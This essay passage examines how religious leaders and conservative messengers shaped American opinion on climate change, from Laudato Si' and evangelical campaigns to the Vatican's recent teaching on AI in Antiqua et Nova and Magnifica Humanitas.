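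For *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis' Laudato Si'*, Buckley (2020) ran a randomized experiment on a nationally representative sample of Catholic voters in the second half of 2015. Some received a message about the environment from Francis, and others received a similar message from unnamed environmental elites. Because the voters were assigned at random, their news habits couldn't affect which message they received. The difference between the groups therefore measures what the pope's name added to the argument.

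Buckley found that the pope's name had an effect on Catholics, including conservatives and the most religious, and that these groups did not respond differently from other Catholics. This is evidence against a general backlash among conservative Catholics, but it also gives little hope that a pope could bring liberals and conservatives together, because the gap between them stays the same if both move by the same amount in the same direction.

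Responses to the encyclical varied sharply with people's existing opinion of Francis's leadership. Politics could therefore matter indirectly, through disputes about other subjects that lower conservatives' opinion of a pope. The encyclical may also have caused a backlash among Catholics who disapproved of Francis, which an average for all conservatives would hide.

*Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of 1,212 American adults in May 2016. The researchers showed half of the participants a photograph of the pope, as Jacobs explains in *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was present among Republicans in particular. Democrats who saw it also felt more personally responsible for causing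 climate change and for reducing it.

A photograph contains no argument, so it presumably worked by reminding people of what they had heard Francis say. The effects were stronger among participants who knew more about his position, but 44% had heard nothing about his position almost a year after the encyclical. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to know of it (29% against 23%), so the people who had heard of the encyclical were not a random sample of the public. Calling something a moral issue is also a modest step, since Republicans could do so without becoming more worried or supporting any law.

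News stories may work differently from photographs. In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort gave 415 people a story about either climate change or poverty, and the pope appeared in half of the stories. Independents and Catholic Democrats responded differently to his presence. The result for Catholic Democrats may be unreliable because only about 104 people read each of the four stories. Even if half of the participants were Catholic and half of those Catholics were Democrats, only about 26 Catholic Democrats would have read each story.

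The experiments avoid the main flaw in the surveys, but they leave out the public argument about the encyclical. Someone who sees a photograph or a short message in a questionnaire doesn't also hear a radio host attack the pope. Li and colleagues in effect measured the encyclical and the argument together. If that argument drove some conservatives away, experiments of this kind would not detect it.

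The evidence supports some parts of the popular story. The encyclical did not produce a broad rise in concern in its first weeks, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* reported. Liberals and conservatives also diverged over how far to believe Francis on climate change, both in the original surveys and among the people interviewed twice. The evidence does not establish the most dramatic claim, that the encyclical made conservatives less concerned about the climate. Only the comparison between people who had heard of it and people who had not suggests this, and the experiments found no such reaction among conservatives as a group.

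Landrum and Vasquez (2020) reviewed the published studies and public data in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*. They found evidence that conservatives and liberals responded differently to the encyclical, along with signs of a small, possibly temporary, overall rise in concern. The encyclical did not bring Catholics of the two parties together. In a 2022 Pew survey quoted in *Climate Change Communication*, a student essay from the University of Notre Dame, 82% of Democratic Catholics and 25% of Republican Catholics called climate change an extremely or very serious problem.

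### Bishops, parishes and politicians

Most Catholics don't read encyclicals, so they depend on others to tell them what the pope has written. Bishops are the obvious people to do this, because they oversee the schools, property and publications of their dioceses and have a duty to pass on Church teaching.

Sabrina Danielsen, Daniel DiLeo and Emily Burke collected 12,077 columns that bishops published in the official publications of 171 of the 178 American dioceses between June 2014 and June 2019. They described the results in Religion News Service's *Study: Most US Catholic bishops kept silent on Francis' climate change push* (2021). Only 93 columns (0.8%) mentioned climate change, a rate of about one per diocese every nine years. The 93 columns came from 53 of the 201 bishops, and in 69% of the dioceses no bishop's column mentioned the subject, according to Newswise's *U.S. bishops silent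 on moral issue of climate change, new study finds*.

The few bishops who wrote about it often left out what Francis had said. Of the 93 columns, 44 made no reference to Church teaching on climate change. Fifty-six described climate change as real, 29 called it urgent, and 14 affirmed the scientific consensus. Nine named a particular policy, such as the Paris Agreement. In six, the bishop played down the pope's authority to teach on the subject, which is similar to what Li and colleagues observed among conservative lay Catholics.

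Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke suspect that political conservatism explains much of the silence. Bishops wrote readily about abortion and other contested issues, so they weren't avoiding politics in general. Their columns about *Laudato Si'* mentioned abortion as often as climate change, though the encyclical mentions abortion once and climate change 24 times. In a 2016 survey, 47% of the bishops who responded named Fox News as their main source of cable news. But the researchers concede that they haven't proved the cause, and that some bishops may have promoted the encyclical in other ways. Silence also doesn't always mean disbelief. The psychologist Gregg Sparkman, discussing a later study of American Christian leaders in Boston College's *Climate silence*, says that nine in ten of them believe people can do something about climate change.

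Parishes did little better than the bishops' columns at spreading word of the encyclical. Li and colleagues cite a survey from mid-July 2015 in which 40% of American Catholics had heard of it, and 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. By October, 56% of Catholics had heard about the pope's views on warming through the media, according to Religion News Service. Although the Church had an unusually direct way to reach its members, they mostly heard about the letter the same way as everyone else.

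People who learned of the encyclical from the news often heard the objections to it at the same time. Several radio hosts, including Rush Limbaugh, called the pope's criticism of capitalism Marxist or socialist. Peggy Noonan, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, wrote that Francis was acting on "unsettled science".

Catholic Republicans in politics were more careful. Climate Home News quotes Jeb Bush, then a presidential candidate, as saying that he didn't get economic policy from "my bishops or my cardinals or my pope". Rick Santorum, a former senator, said the Church had been wrong about science a few times and should leave it to scientists. Both men argued that the climate lay outside Francis's competence, without attacking him as a religious leader. This showed other conservative Catholics how to ignore the letter while still respecting the pope. A pollster who asked only whether people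 liked Francis could have missed this kind of source derogation.

### Conditions for crossing party lines

The American response to *Laudato Si'* suggests four conditions that a papal warning must meet to persuade people in both parties, though a single encyclical cannot establish them. The figures from 2015 also provide a baseline for judging a later letter on another subject.

| Condition | What to check | Result in 2015 |
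|---|---|---|
| Catholics in the two parties start with similar views of the danger | The party gap among Catholics just before the letter | 38 points on whether humans are changing the climate |
| Conservative Catholics keep trusting the pope on this subject | The same people's ratings of his credibility on it before and after, as well as his general popularity | Ratings diverged along political lines |
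| Catholic Republican politicians agree with him or stay quiet | What they say in the first weeks | Bush and Santorum said the subject was outside his competence |
| Bishops and priests repeat the message | The share of Catholics who hear it at Mass, and the share of bishops' columns that mention it | About 9% of Catholics within a month, and 0.8% of columns over five years |

Success should be measured by how much the gap between Catholic Republicans and Catholic Democrats narrows, rather than by average concern, which can rise because of Democrats alone. Even equal gains in both parties would leave the gap unchanged. Researchers would need to question the same people before the letter, soon after it and a year later, since the gains of 2015 may have faded. They would also need an experiment like Buckley's to find out how much of any change was due to the pope's name. If a later letter met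 all four conditions and the gap still did not narrow, the conditions are not sufficient. If the gap narrowed although the bishops had said nothing, their silence in 2015 probably mattered less than it seems to have.

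## What evangelical and Republican climate advocates achieved

Some American evangelicals and Republicans tried to persuade their own side to support action on climate change. Evangelicals have no leader who can decide their official teaching on the climate, as a pope can for Catholics, and the Republicans had to contradict most of their party's leaders.

### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

Eighty-six evangelical leaders published a statement on February 8, 2006, declaring that "human-induced climate change is real" and asking Congress to limit carbon dioxide emissions. They called their coalition the Evangelical Climate Initiative. Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* (2006) reported that the signers included Rick Warren, a megachurch pastor and best-selling author, and the American heads of two large Christian charities, World Vision and the Salvation Army. The presidents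 of 39 evangelical colleges also signed, according to Sojourners.

The organizer, Jim Ball, presented warming as a threat to the poor more than to nature. In June 2007 he testified to senators that warming would worsen the hunger, drought and disease that evangelical charities were already fighting (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *An Examination of the Views of Religious Organizations Regarding Global Warming*, 2011). His group planned to spend nearly half a million dollars on publicity, including spots on Fox News and Christian radio. He estimated that more than 30 million Americans had heard the group's message.

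A 2005 poll of 1,000 evangelicals, which Ball's organization paid for, gave him reason for optimism. Among the political conservatives, 49% agreed that people were causing global warming and must start dealing with it immediately. Ball told Christianity Today that none of their leaders had yet called global warming a serious problem when the poll was taken, and that once evangelicals were convinced, the other numbers would "shoot right up".

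The share of evangelicals who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 70% in 2006 to 58% in 2008, according to Pew surveys reported by Christianity Today. Belief might have fallen further without the initiative, but there is no sign of the rise Ball expected.

Some of the best-known evangelicals had refused to sign. In January 2006, James Dobson, founder of the Christian ministry Focus on the Family, and 21 others wrote to the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an umbrella body for evangelical churches. They asked it to take no official position because global warming was "not a consensus issue", according to the text that Grist published. The NAE then announced that it could not reach a consensus and would not take a stand, as the Acton Institute's *Evangelicals cool toward global warming* noted.

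Richard Cizik, the NAE's Washington lobbyist and a prominent advocate of climate action, withdrew his signature from Ball's statement. He said he wanted to accommodate people who did not yet accept the science. Ball and Cizik both said the NAE had never planned to adopt the statement. But a source told Christianity Today that 34 of the signers sat on the NAE's board or executive committee, so the leadership was clearly divided.

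At an event hosted by the conservative Heritage Foundation in July 2006, the Interfaith Stewardship Alliance, later called the Cornwall Alliance, released a paper disputing the initiative's claims (Knight, 2006, *Evangelical Leaders Say Carbon Dioxide Caps Would Harm Poor*). Its supporters also appealed to concern for the poor. In Christianity Today's *Cool on Climate Change* (2006), the theologian Wayne Grudem argued that limits on carbon dioxide would raise the price of everything people make or transport, and that the poor would suffer most. The alliance also prepared material for pastors to give to their congregations, according to The Banner.

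In March 2007, Dobson and 24 other leaders urged the NAE to silence Cizik or encourage him to resign. None of them belonged to the NAE (Christianity Today, *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President*, 2007). The NAE's board declined to reprimand Cizik (Baptist News Global, *NAE board declines to repriment Cizik for global warming campaign*, 2007) and reaffirmed that protecting the environment was an important moral issue (Cooperman, *Warming affirmed as moral issue*).

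Cizik kept his job until December 2008, when he resigned after saying on public radio that he supported civil unions for same-sex couples. The episode gave his critics a new argument against his climate work. Tony Perkins, one of the leaders who had wanted him out, said it showed the danger of walking through "the green door of environmentalism".

### Rival in-group messengers

A rival in-group messenger is a speaker from the audience's own group who contradicts another of its speakers. Groups without a central authority produce such rivals easily, because anyone with a following can publish a statement and nobody has the power to overrule it. Evangelicals who followed the news in 2006 heard respected leaders on both sides of the climate debate, so they could tell that evangelicals disagreed but not what position the group held overall.

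Both camps appeared before the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works on June 7, 2007. Ball asked for emissions cuts of about 80% by 2050. Russell Moore, who now warns about AI, was then a dean at a Southern Baptist seminary. He agreed that Christians must care for the earth, but said the Bible had no blueprint for climate policy and that many Southern Baptists questioned how much of the warming was human-caused. Later that month the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution against limits on greenhouse gases, after members voted to delete a line supporting government research on cleaner fuels.

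James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, said that Cizik did not represent most evangelicals, and cited a letter from a Southern Baptist official who called the science unsettled. He also put the Cornwall Declaration, an interfaith statement on the environment, into the record. Inhofe could therefore cite evangelical support for opposing climate laws, just as the committee's Democrats could cite Ball.

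This kind of dispute favors the side that opposes action. Ball needed evangelicals to agree that warming was real, dangerous and a reason for new laws, while Dobson's group only needed them to think that good Christians could disagree. Evangelicals who thought so had no religious reason to depart from the usual Republican view.

The averaging model shows how rival arguments can offset each other. In the earlier example, a pastor raised a father's support for an AI safety-testing law from 35 to about 43. Suppose a second pastor tells him that such laws hurt the poor, and he gives that thought a value of 10 and a weight of 1. His support falls to about 39. If he was also relying on his pastors to learn what Christians in general think, he no longer can, because they disagree.

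Opponents also gave evangelicals reasons to distrust Ball and his allies. The Hewlett Foundation, which had contributed to the initiative, also funded abortion-rights groups. Moore told the senators that nobody was accusing Ball's organization of secretly supporting abortion, but he asked why such a foundation would want to pay for evangelical advocacy. He also objected that the chairman of the Democratic National Committee saw evangelical concern about the environment as a way to win votes. Money and praise from the left made it easier to treat fellow evangelicals as if they were working for it.

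Nobody has measured how much the rivalry changed opinion. The lack of a central authority cannot be the whole explanation, because Catholics have one and still divided by party after *Laudato Si'*. The initiative survived the pressure, with 20 more leaders signing and only three withdrawing by June 2007.

### What dissent cost Bob Inglis

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, was hard to dismiss as a liberal because he had a lifetime rating of 93 from the American Conservative Union, according to KUNC's *Ousted By Tea Party, Rep. Inglis Looks Back* (2011). He admitted in The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* that he at first rejected action on climate change simply because Al Gore supported it. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. In June 2010 he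 lost his party's primary to Trey Gowdy, a more conservative challenger.

Inglis had angered Republican voters in several ways, although people often attribute his defeat to his belief in climate change. Just before the runoff, Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* named his vote for the 2008 bank bailout as his biggest sin. He had also opposed President Bush's troop surge in Iraq and voted to reprimand a fellow South Carolina Republican for shouting "You lie!" at President Obama. *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate* (Lehman, 2010) reported that Inglis himself thought calling climate change real had done the most damage. One lost primary can't show which of these mattered most, but other Republicans may still have taken the defeat as a warning.

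Inglis went on to make climate advocacy his career. In 2012 he launched an initiative at George Mason University that became the group republicEn in 2014, according to the university's Center for Climate Change Communication. In 2018 he began a 14-stop national tour to promote a carbon tax, Euronews (2018) reported. He could speak more freely than he had in Congress, but he had less standing in his party. Messengers who dissent can lose the good standing that gave their group a reason to listen. By 2015 Inglis had far fewer Republican friends, and he told The Washington Times (2015) that people had avoided being photographed with him after he spoke out.

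### Experiments that changed the speaker's party

The risk of speaking out may also make the few who do more persuasive. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) describes a survey experiment that compared corrections of false climate claims from different sources. Corrections from Republicans persuaded people of all parties more than corrections from scientists did, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans who correct such claims attract attention because doing so is rare and potentially risky for them. If they are right, the advantage would shrink as more Republicans spoke up, although people would then also take a cue from how many were speaking.

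Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, describe a larger test. In July 2018 they showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security. They attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or nobody, which made ten versions.

When the environmental appeal came from Republican leaders, Republican respondents became more likely to see warming as a threat to the environment (p = 0.03) and to believe that scientists agree about its causes (p = 0.04). Their support for laws promoting renewable energy also appeared to rise, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09). When the same appeal came from Democratic leaders, Republicans became more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax (p = 0.05). Even the environmental appeal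 did not help when it came from climate scientists, and attributing the security appeal to them lowered belief across the whole sample that warming was happening (p = 0.01).

These results are only suggestive. If a third of the sample was Republican, only about 60 Republicans read each version. The researchers measured seven attitudes and compared eight named-source versions with the unnamed ones, which makes 56 comparisons among Republicans. Five or six of these would fall below p = 0.10 by chance alone, and Bolsen and colleagues discuss seven that did. All seven went in the direction they predicted, though, while about half would have gone the other way by chance. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reached the less hopeful conclusion stated in its title.

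### Advertisements in two congressional districts

Inglis also spoke in the strongest test of conservative messengers outside a questionnaire, which Matthew Goldberg and colleagues published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2021. The Journalist's Resource describes the design and results. The other speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general who talked about military bases affected by rising seas; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank.

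The researchers chose two politically competitive districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly assigned their ZIP codes to receive the videos or not. The videos ran on Facebook, YouTube and other sites for a month in the summer of 2019. According to Grist, an advertising company aimed them at conservatives with middling views on climate change. The team surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterward. Half of the second group lived in the ZIP codes with ads and had received an average of about seven videos each.

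| Belief after the campaign | Republicans without ads | Republicans with ads | Democrats without ads | Democrats with ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | not given | not given |

These are large effects for an online campaign. But the second survey included only 540 Republicans. If they were split evenly between the two groups, each difference among Republicans has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the 7-point rise in belief that warming is real could be due to chance. The 16-point rise in concern for future generations is almost certainly not. The true margins are somewhat wider because the study assigned whole ZIP codes, rather than individuals, to each group.

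The ads hardly changed the gap between the parties on whether warming is real (54 points without the ads, 53 with them) or whether humans are causing it (57 points without, 56 with), because Democrats moved as well. The campaign seems to have brought the parties closer together only on harm to future generations, where The Journalist's Resource mentions no gain among Democrats.

The experiment also could not isolate the effect of the messengers, because nobody saw the same arguments from a liberal or an unknown speaker. The arguments themselves may have caused most of the effect. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted, and they did not test the ads in heavily Republican districts, where neighbors and local politicians might oppose the message more strongly.

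### Lectures to evangelical students

Hayhoe has also been the subject of two studies at evangelical colleges. The first, *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (Webb and Hayhoe, 2017), tested her lecture on students at Houghton College in New York. The study had 88 participants, according to a college announcement (Hillman, 2017). About half were conservatives and Republicans, and 63% called themselves evangelicals, according to Skeptical Science. Students accepted climate science more after the lecture, and a recording worked as well as a live talk.

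A larger study followed at three evangelical institutions, in New York, Texas and Canada. Hayhoe, Bloom and Webb report in *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* that after students watched a recorded lecture, there were gains on almost every question, and the most conservative group gained as much as the others. The share who were concerned about warming rose from below 50% to over 70%, according to figures quoted by The Christian Post. Most of the gains were still statistically significant a month later, which is the best evidence from any of these trials on how long the effects last.

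Some students saw a version of the lecture without its Christian content. Their views changed just as much, except on a question about Christian responsibility. The researchers suggest that the setting, an evangelical college with a faculty sponsor, may have mattered more than the religious content. If so, in-group messengers wouldn't need a scriptural argument for every policy. But all of the students were in that setting, so the study can't show that it mattered.

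Both studies compared students before and after a lecture, and neither seems to have had a group that heard no lecture. Some students may have given the answers they thought their college wanted. One of the researchers, Doug Hayhoe, is the lecturer's father, as Physics World notes. Evangelicals usually hear more than one side outside the classroom, and the evangelical critic in The Christian Post asked what would have happened if the students had too.

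### Why the party gap kept growing

In Gallup's polls, Republicans and Democrats kept moving apart on whether warming has begun. The gains in these trials could all be real without visibly changing that trend.

Few people received such messages. Two of the 435 congressional districts contain about half a percent of the population, so a lasting 10-point gain among their Republicans would raise the national Republican figure by about 0.05 points. The Evangelical Climate Initiative reached far more people, but its half-million dollars came to less than two cents for each of the 30 million who supposedly heard its message. Most probably heard it once or twice in the news rather than seven times in a month.

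Outside experiments, climate advocates also faced continuing opposition. According to Tooley's *Evangelicals tussle over global warming*, Dobson used his national radio program in May 2006 to attack international limits on emissions as anti-capitalist. In February 2007, the televangelist Jerry Falwell preached a sermon on "The Myth of Global Warming". In an experiment described in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, a statement that scientists agree about the climate lost much of its effect on nearly all partisans when it appeared with a message politicizing the science. If the effect of an advertisement also fades within weeks, its sponsors must keep paying to run it to compete with daily talk radio.

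Economic interests reinforced the party's opposition to limits on carbon. At the 2007 hearing, Senator Christopher Bond of Missouri opposed climate bills that he said would hurt coal-dependent states, manufacturing jobs and families who could not afford their heating. A Republican from a coal-dependent state could please employers, voters and party leaders by opposing the limits, so a pastor's moral appeal had to outweigh the benefit of pleasing all three groups.

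That alignment was still incomplete in 2007. Companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy were calling for large cuts in emissions, and two Republican governors had signed laws requiring cuts of 80% by 2050. One of them, Tim Pawlenty of Minnesota, was an evangelical. But twelve years later, none of the four conservative speakers Goldberg's team used held elected office.

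## What the Vatican teaches about AI

Catholic teaching on AI began under Pope Francis. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge whose first signers included Microsoft and IBM. Signers promised to make their AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Francis urged governments to adopt a binding treaty on AI. That June he told the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

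### *Antiqua et Nova*

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, published *Antiqua et Nova* ("Ancient and New"). Filipović, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a doctrinal note that brings together what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI. Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication, so it is official teaching, but it ranks below an encyclical because it is not a letter from the pope himself. The doctrine office has often used such notes to correct errors, but *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one has a different purpose. The dicasteries wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, who would have to pass the teaching on.

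Much of the note is about what a human being is, although news coverage, as Commonweal observed, focused on its call for regulation. The note starts with how computer scientists have defined intelligence. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if people can't tell its behavior from a person's. Both define intelligence by what a machine does, regardless of how it does it.

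The dicasteries reply that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. They follow the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that people grasp some truths directly and reason their way to others. In their view, body and soul form a single nature, so experiences such as growing up, falling ill and reconciling after a quarrel shape how people think. People also learn with and from each other, and they seek truth for its own sake, including moral truth and ultimately God.

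An AI system calculates from data, without a body or a life of its own to learn from. The dicasteries conclude that it can imitate some results of human thought but cannot think. They would prefer that people see AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

No achievement by a machine could refute this conclusion. The dicasteries accept this in a footnote, writing that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". Their claims about AI's abilities can go out of date, however, and some already have. They describe AI systems as typically narrow, each built for a task such as translating or predicting a storm, which does not fit today's leading systems. They also say that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it might do so later.

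The distinction between human and artificial intelligence matters to the Vatican because it bears on human worth. The dicasteries hold that people's worth comes from being made in the image of God, not from their abilities, so a machine with greater abilities would not make them worth less. An unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have this worth in full. Catholics who oppose abortion already accept this premise, so the Vatican can start from a shared belief when it addresses many American conservatives about AI.

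### Responsibility, work, deception and war

Francis had said that a machine can choose among options using rules or statistics, but that only human beings can decide in their hearts. The dicasteries infer that a person must always answer for what an AI system does. They admit this is difficult, because large neural networks reach their results in ways that are hard to trace. They want regulation that keeps organizations accountable for how they use AI, and say users share responsibility with developers. For example, a hospital may use AI to help diagnose a patient, but doctors must decide on the treatment.

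The dicasteries acknowledge that AI can create jobs and make people more productive, but say it often forces workers to keep up with machines, puts them under constant surveillance and leaves them with repetitive tasks. They also warn that human labor could lose its economic value as AI improves. In Catholic teaching, people work to earn a living, but also to develop as persons, form relationships and contribute to their community. Government payments to everyone who lost their job to AI would therefore solve only part of the problem.

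The dicasteries call it a grave ethical violation to pass AI off as a person for fraudulent purposes. They also worry about people who know they are talking to a machine. Children who get used to chatbots may come to treat teachers as dispensers of information, and lonely adults may settle for imitations of friendship. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) do wider damage, because people who have seen enough of them may stop believing anything they see.

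The section on war repeats Francis's call to ban the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The dicasteries argue that such weapons lack moral judgment and make it easier to go to war, which Catholic teaching permits only as a last resort. They also fear an arms race.

The dicasteries also discuss existential risk in this section. They think it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and they note that some researchers fear for the survival of humanity. They write that this danger "demands serious attention", but they consider the misuse of AI by malicious people a "more immediate and pressing concern", given the atrocities people have committed throughout history.

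The discussion of responsibility includes a few sentences on loss of control. The dicasteries write that as AI models become better at learning independently, people may become less able to control them. They ask how to make sure that AI works for people and not against them, and call this a critical question, but they do not describe how a system might come to do the opposite of what its makers wanted.

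### Leo XIV and the new industrial revolution

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on May 8. Two days later, Leo told them that he had taken his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about the condition of industrial workers in his 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV said that AI was part of another industrial revolution, which brought new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. According to the Catholic Herald (2025), he considers the present change as significant as the industrial revolution of the nineteenth century.

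Leo XIII defended private property and condemned socialism, but he also taught that employers owed workers a living wage and that workers could organize. Neither American party holds quite this combination of views. The combination may help Leo XIV with conservatives who disliked Francis's criticism of capitalism, because he can point out that Leo XIII, whose example he is following, opposed socialism.

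The comparison also makes AI a question about society as a whole. Leo asks who will profit from it, who will lose work and who had a say, as well as the engineer's question of whether a system works as its designers intended. In December 2025 he told a Vatican conference that AI raised concerns about people's openness to truth and beauty and their capacity for wonder. According to Inside the Vatican's *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5* (2025), his main question that day was what it means to be human at this moment.

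The parallel with 1891 is weak in one respect. Factory owners needed workers to run their machines, so workers could win better conditions by striking. A strike has much less force if AI does the work itself. Leo XIII's remedies may therefore do little for people whom AI replaces entirely, though they could still help those who work alongside it.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican published it ten days later at an event where a co-founder of Anthropic also spoke. Church leaders had by then been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (US bishops' conference, 2026).

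In a summary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Vatican's department for social questions, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, outlines the letter as follows.

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| Opening | The Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem |
| Chapter 1 | How the Church interprets new conditions in the light of the Gospel |
| Chapter 2 | Human dignity and the principles of Catholic social teaching |
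| Chapter 3 | Technology, power and the human person |
| Chapter 4 | Truth, work and freedom |
| Chapter 5 | War, and the choice between a "culture of power" and a "civilization of love" |
| Conclusion | Human greatness in the light of God becoming human |

The universal destination of goods, one of the principles in chapter 2, means that the goods of the earth are for everyone, even when they have private owners. Applied to AI, it suggests that a company may own a powerful system but should not keep all of its benefits. Subsidiarity, another principle in the chapter, means that larger institutions should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do well. Both sides of the American dispute over preemption could cite it. States could argue that they can protect children from chatbots themselves, and the federal government could argue that only a national rule can deal with a system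 people use in every state.

**Babel and Jerusalem.** In the book of Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them and confuses their language. In the book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official gathers discouraged people to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem, with each family repairing a stretch. Both groups build, so the contrast is in how they do it. In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) told his audience not to fear AI, but to choose carefully how they build. He wants AI's designers and the people it affects to take part together, as the families of Jerusalem did.

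The choice matters because, in the Vatican's view, technology is not neutral and its effects do not depend only on how people use it. *Antiqua et Nova* had already argued that products reflect the outlook of the people who develop, own and regulate them. For instance, a company that makes a chatbot for teenagers must decide whether to keep them talking or encourage them to see their friends. Either design builds in an idea of what is good for them. In August 2026, Leo told Catholic legislators that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values in AI systems, according to National Catholic Reporter.

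**Disarming AI.** The encyclical's best-known demand is that the world "disarm" AI. Leo said at its presentation that he chose a strong word to get people's attention. He explained that AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, but also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. These comparisons suggest different policies. Nuclear disarmament means getting rid of warheads, while countries that use nuclear energy keep their reactors and let inspectors in. Most of what Leo says about AI is closer to the approach to nuclear energy. He asks for moral judgment and public control over a technology he expects people to keep using, and he praises scientists who hope to relieve suffering with it. Except when he is talking about weapons, he asks for less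 than the word "disarm" suggests.

**Power.** Leo said he had heard troubling accounts of algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare, jobs or security, and he spoke of those who have no voice in decisions that will exclude them. *Antiqua et Nova* had warned that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI and could use it to steer public opinion. In August, Leo added that poorer countries risk becoming dependent on richer ones. His complaint about concentrated power is wider than the usual American one about a few California companies, since an American company that behaved well at home could still leave other countries dependent on it.

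**Truth, work and freedom.** Chapter 4 puts truth first, because people who can't tell what is real can't judge anything else well. The Vatican summary names education as the main remedy. It says work loses its human value when efficiency becomes the dominant standard, which extends *Antiqua et Nova*'s argument about jobs. The threat to freedom comes from people's dependence on digital services that collect huge amounts of data about them. Leo asks for fair rules here as well as education, since a teenager can't be expected to resist a product that experts designed to hold attention.

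**War.** The encyclical's last main chapter is about automating life-and-death decisions. Leo describes a "culture of power" in which people care more about whether a weapon works than whether using it is right, and more about military results than about protecting human life. The alternative is the "civilization of love," Pope Paul VI's phrase for a society based on justice, brotherhood and dialogue. Leo said some autonomous weapons were already practically beyond human control.

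### What the encyclical asks people to do

Leo's requests to governments are the most specific. In his August speech to the legislators (Holy See Press Office, 2026), he quoted the encyclical's call for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He added that legislation should protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, make AI more transparent and strengthen democratic institutions. He also told the legislators that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it.

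Both a law requiring companies to test their systems for safety and a privacy law requiring no testing would fit these requests. Leo does not say in his speeches how capable a system must be before special rules apply, which tests it should pass, or who should be able to stop its release. Republicans and Democrats who accept the encyclical could still disagree about nearly every bill.

Leo's message to companies is mostly about conscience. He asks the people who design AI to consider everyone it affects and never to separate technical decisions from moral responsibility. He also wants independent oversight, so he evidently doesn't think good intentions are enough.

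The encyclical tells believers to stay alert, avoid hostile language, practice justice, see events from the victims' side, keep talking to people who disagree, and pray. A parish could start on all of this without waiting for Congress. But none of it requires Catholics to take a position on a particular bill, so priests could preach the encyclical faithfully without changing how anyone votes.

### Losing control of very capable AI

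People can lose control of AI by building a system that nobody can stop, or by handing over decisions until they no longer know how to make them. Leo has written and spoken mostly about the second. In July 2026 he told a United Nations summit that the encyclical arose partly from accounts of "the loss of human agency in critical areas", according to The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026). When he presented the encyclical in May, the only systems he described as beyond human control were weapons.

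The Vatican's summary says that AI, which lacks experiences, values and feelings, "cannot and should not" take on responsibility or supremacy over human intelligence. It makes sense that a machine cannot be morally responsible, but a system without feelings or a conscience might still gain power over people. The summary does not discuss superintelligence or explain how to prevent such a system from taking power.

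Leo's reply on the papal plane in September 2026 showed he takes such fears seriously. But a remark to a reporter has much less authority than an encyclical, and a bishop who wanted to teach about loss of control would have little to quote from it.

### The address to AI scientists

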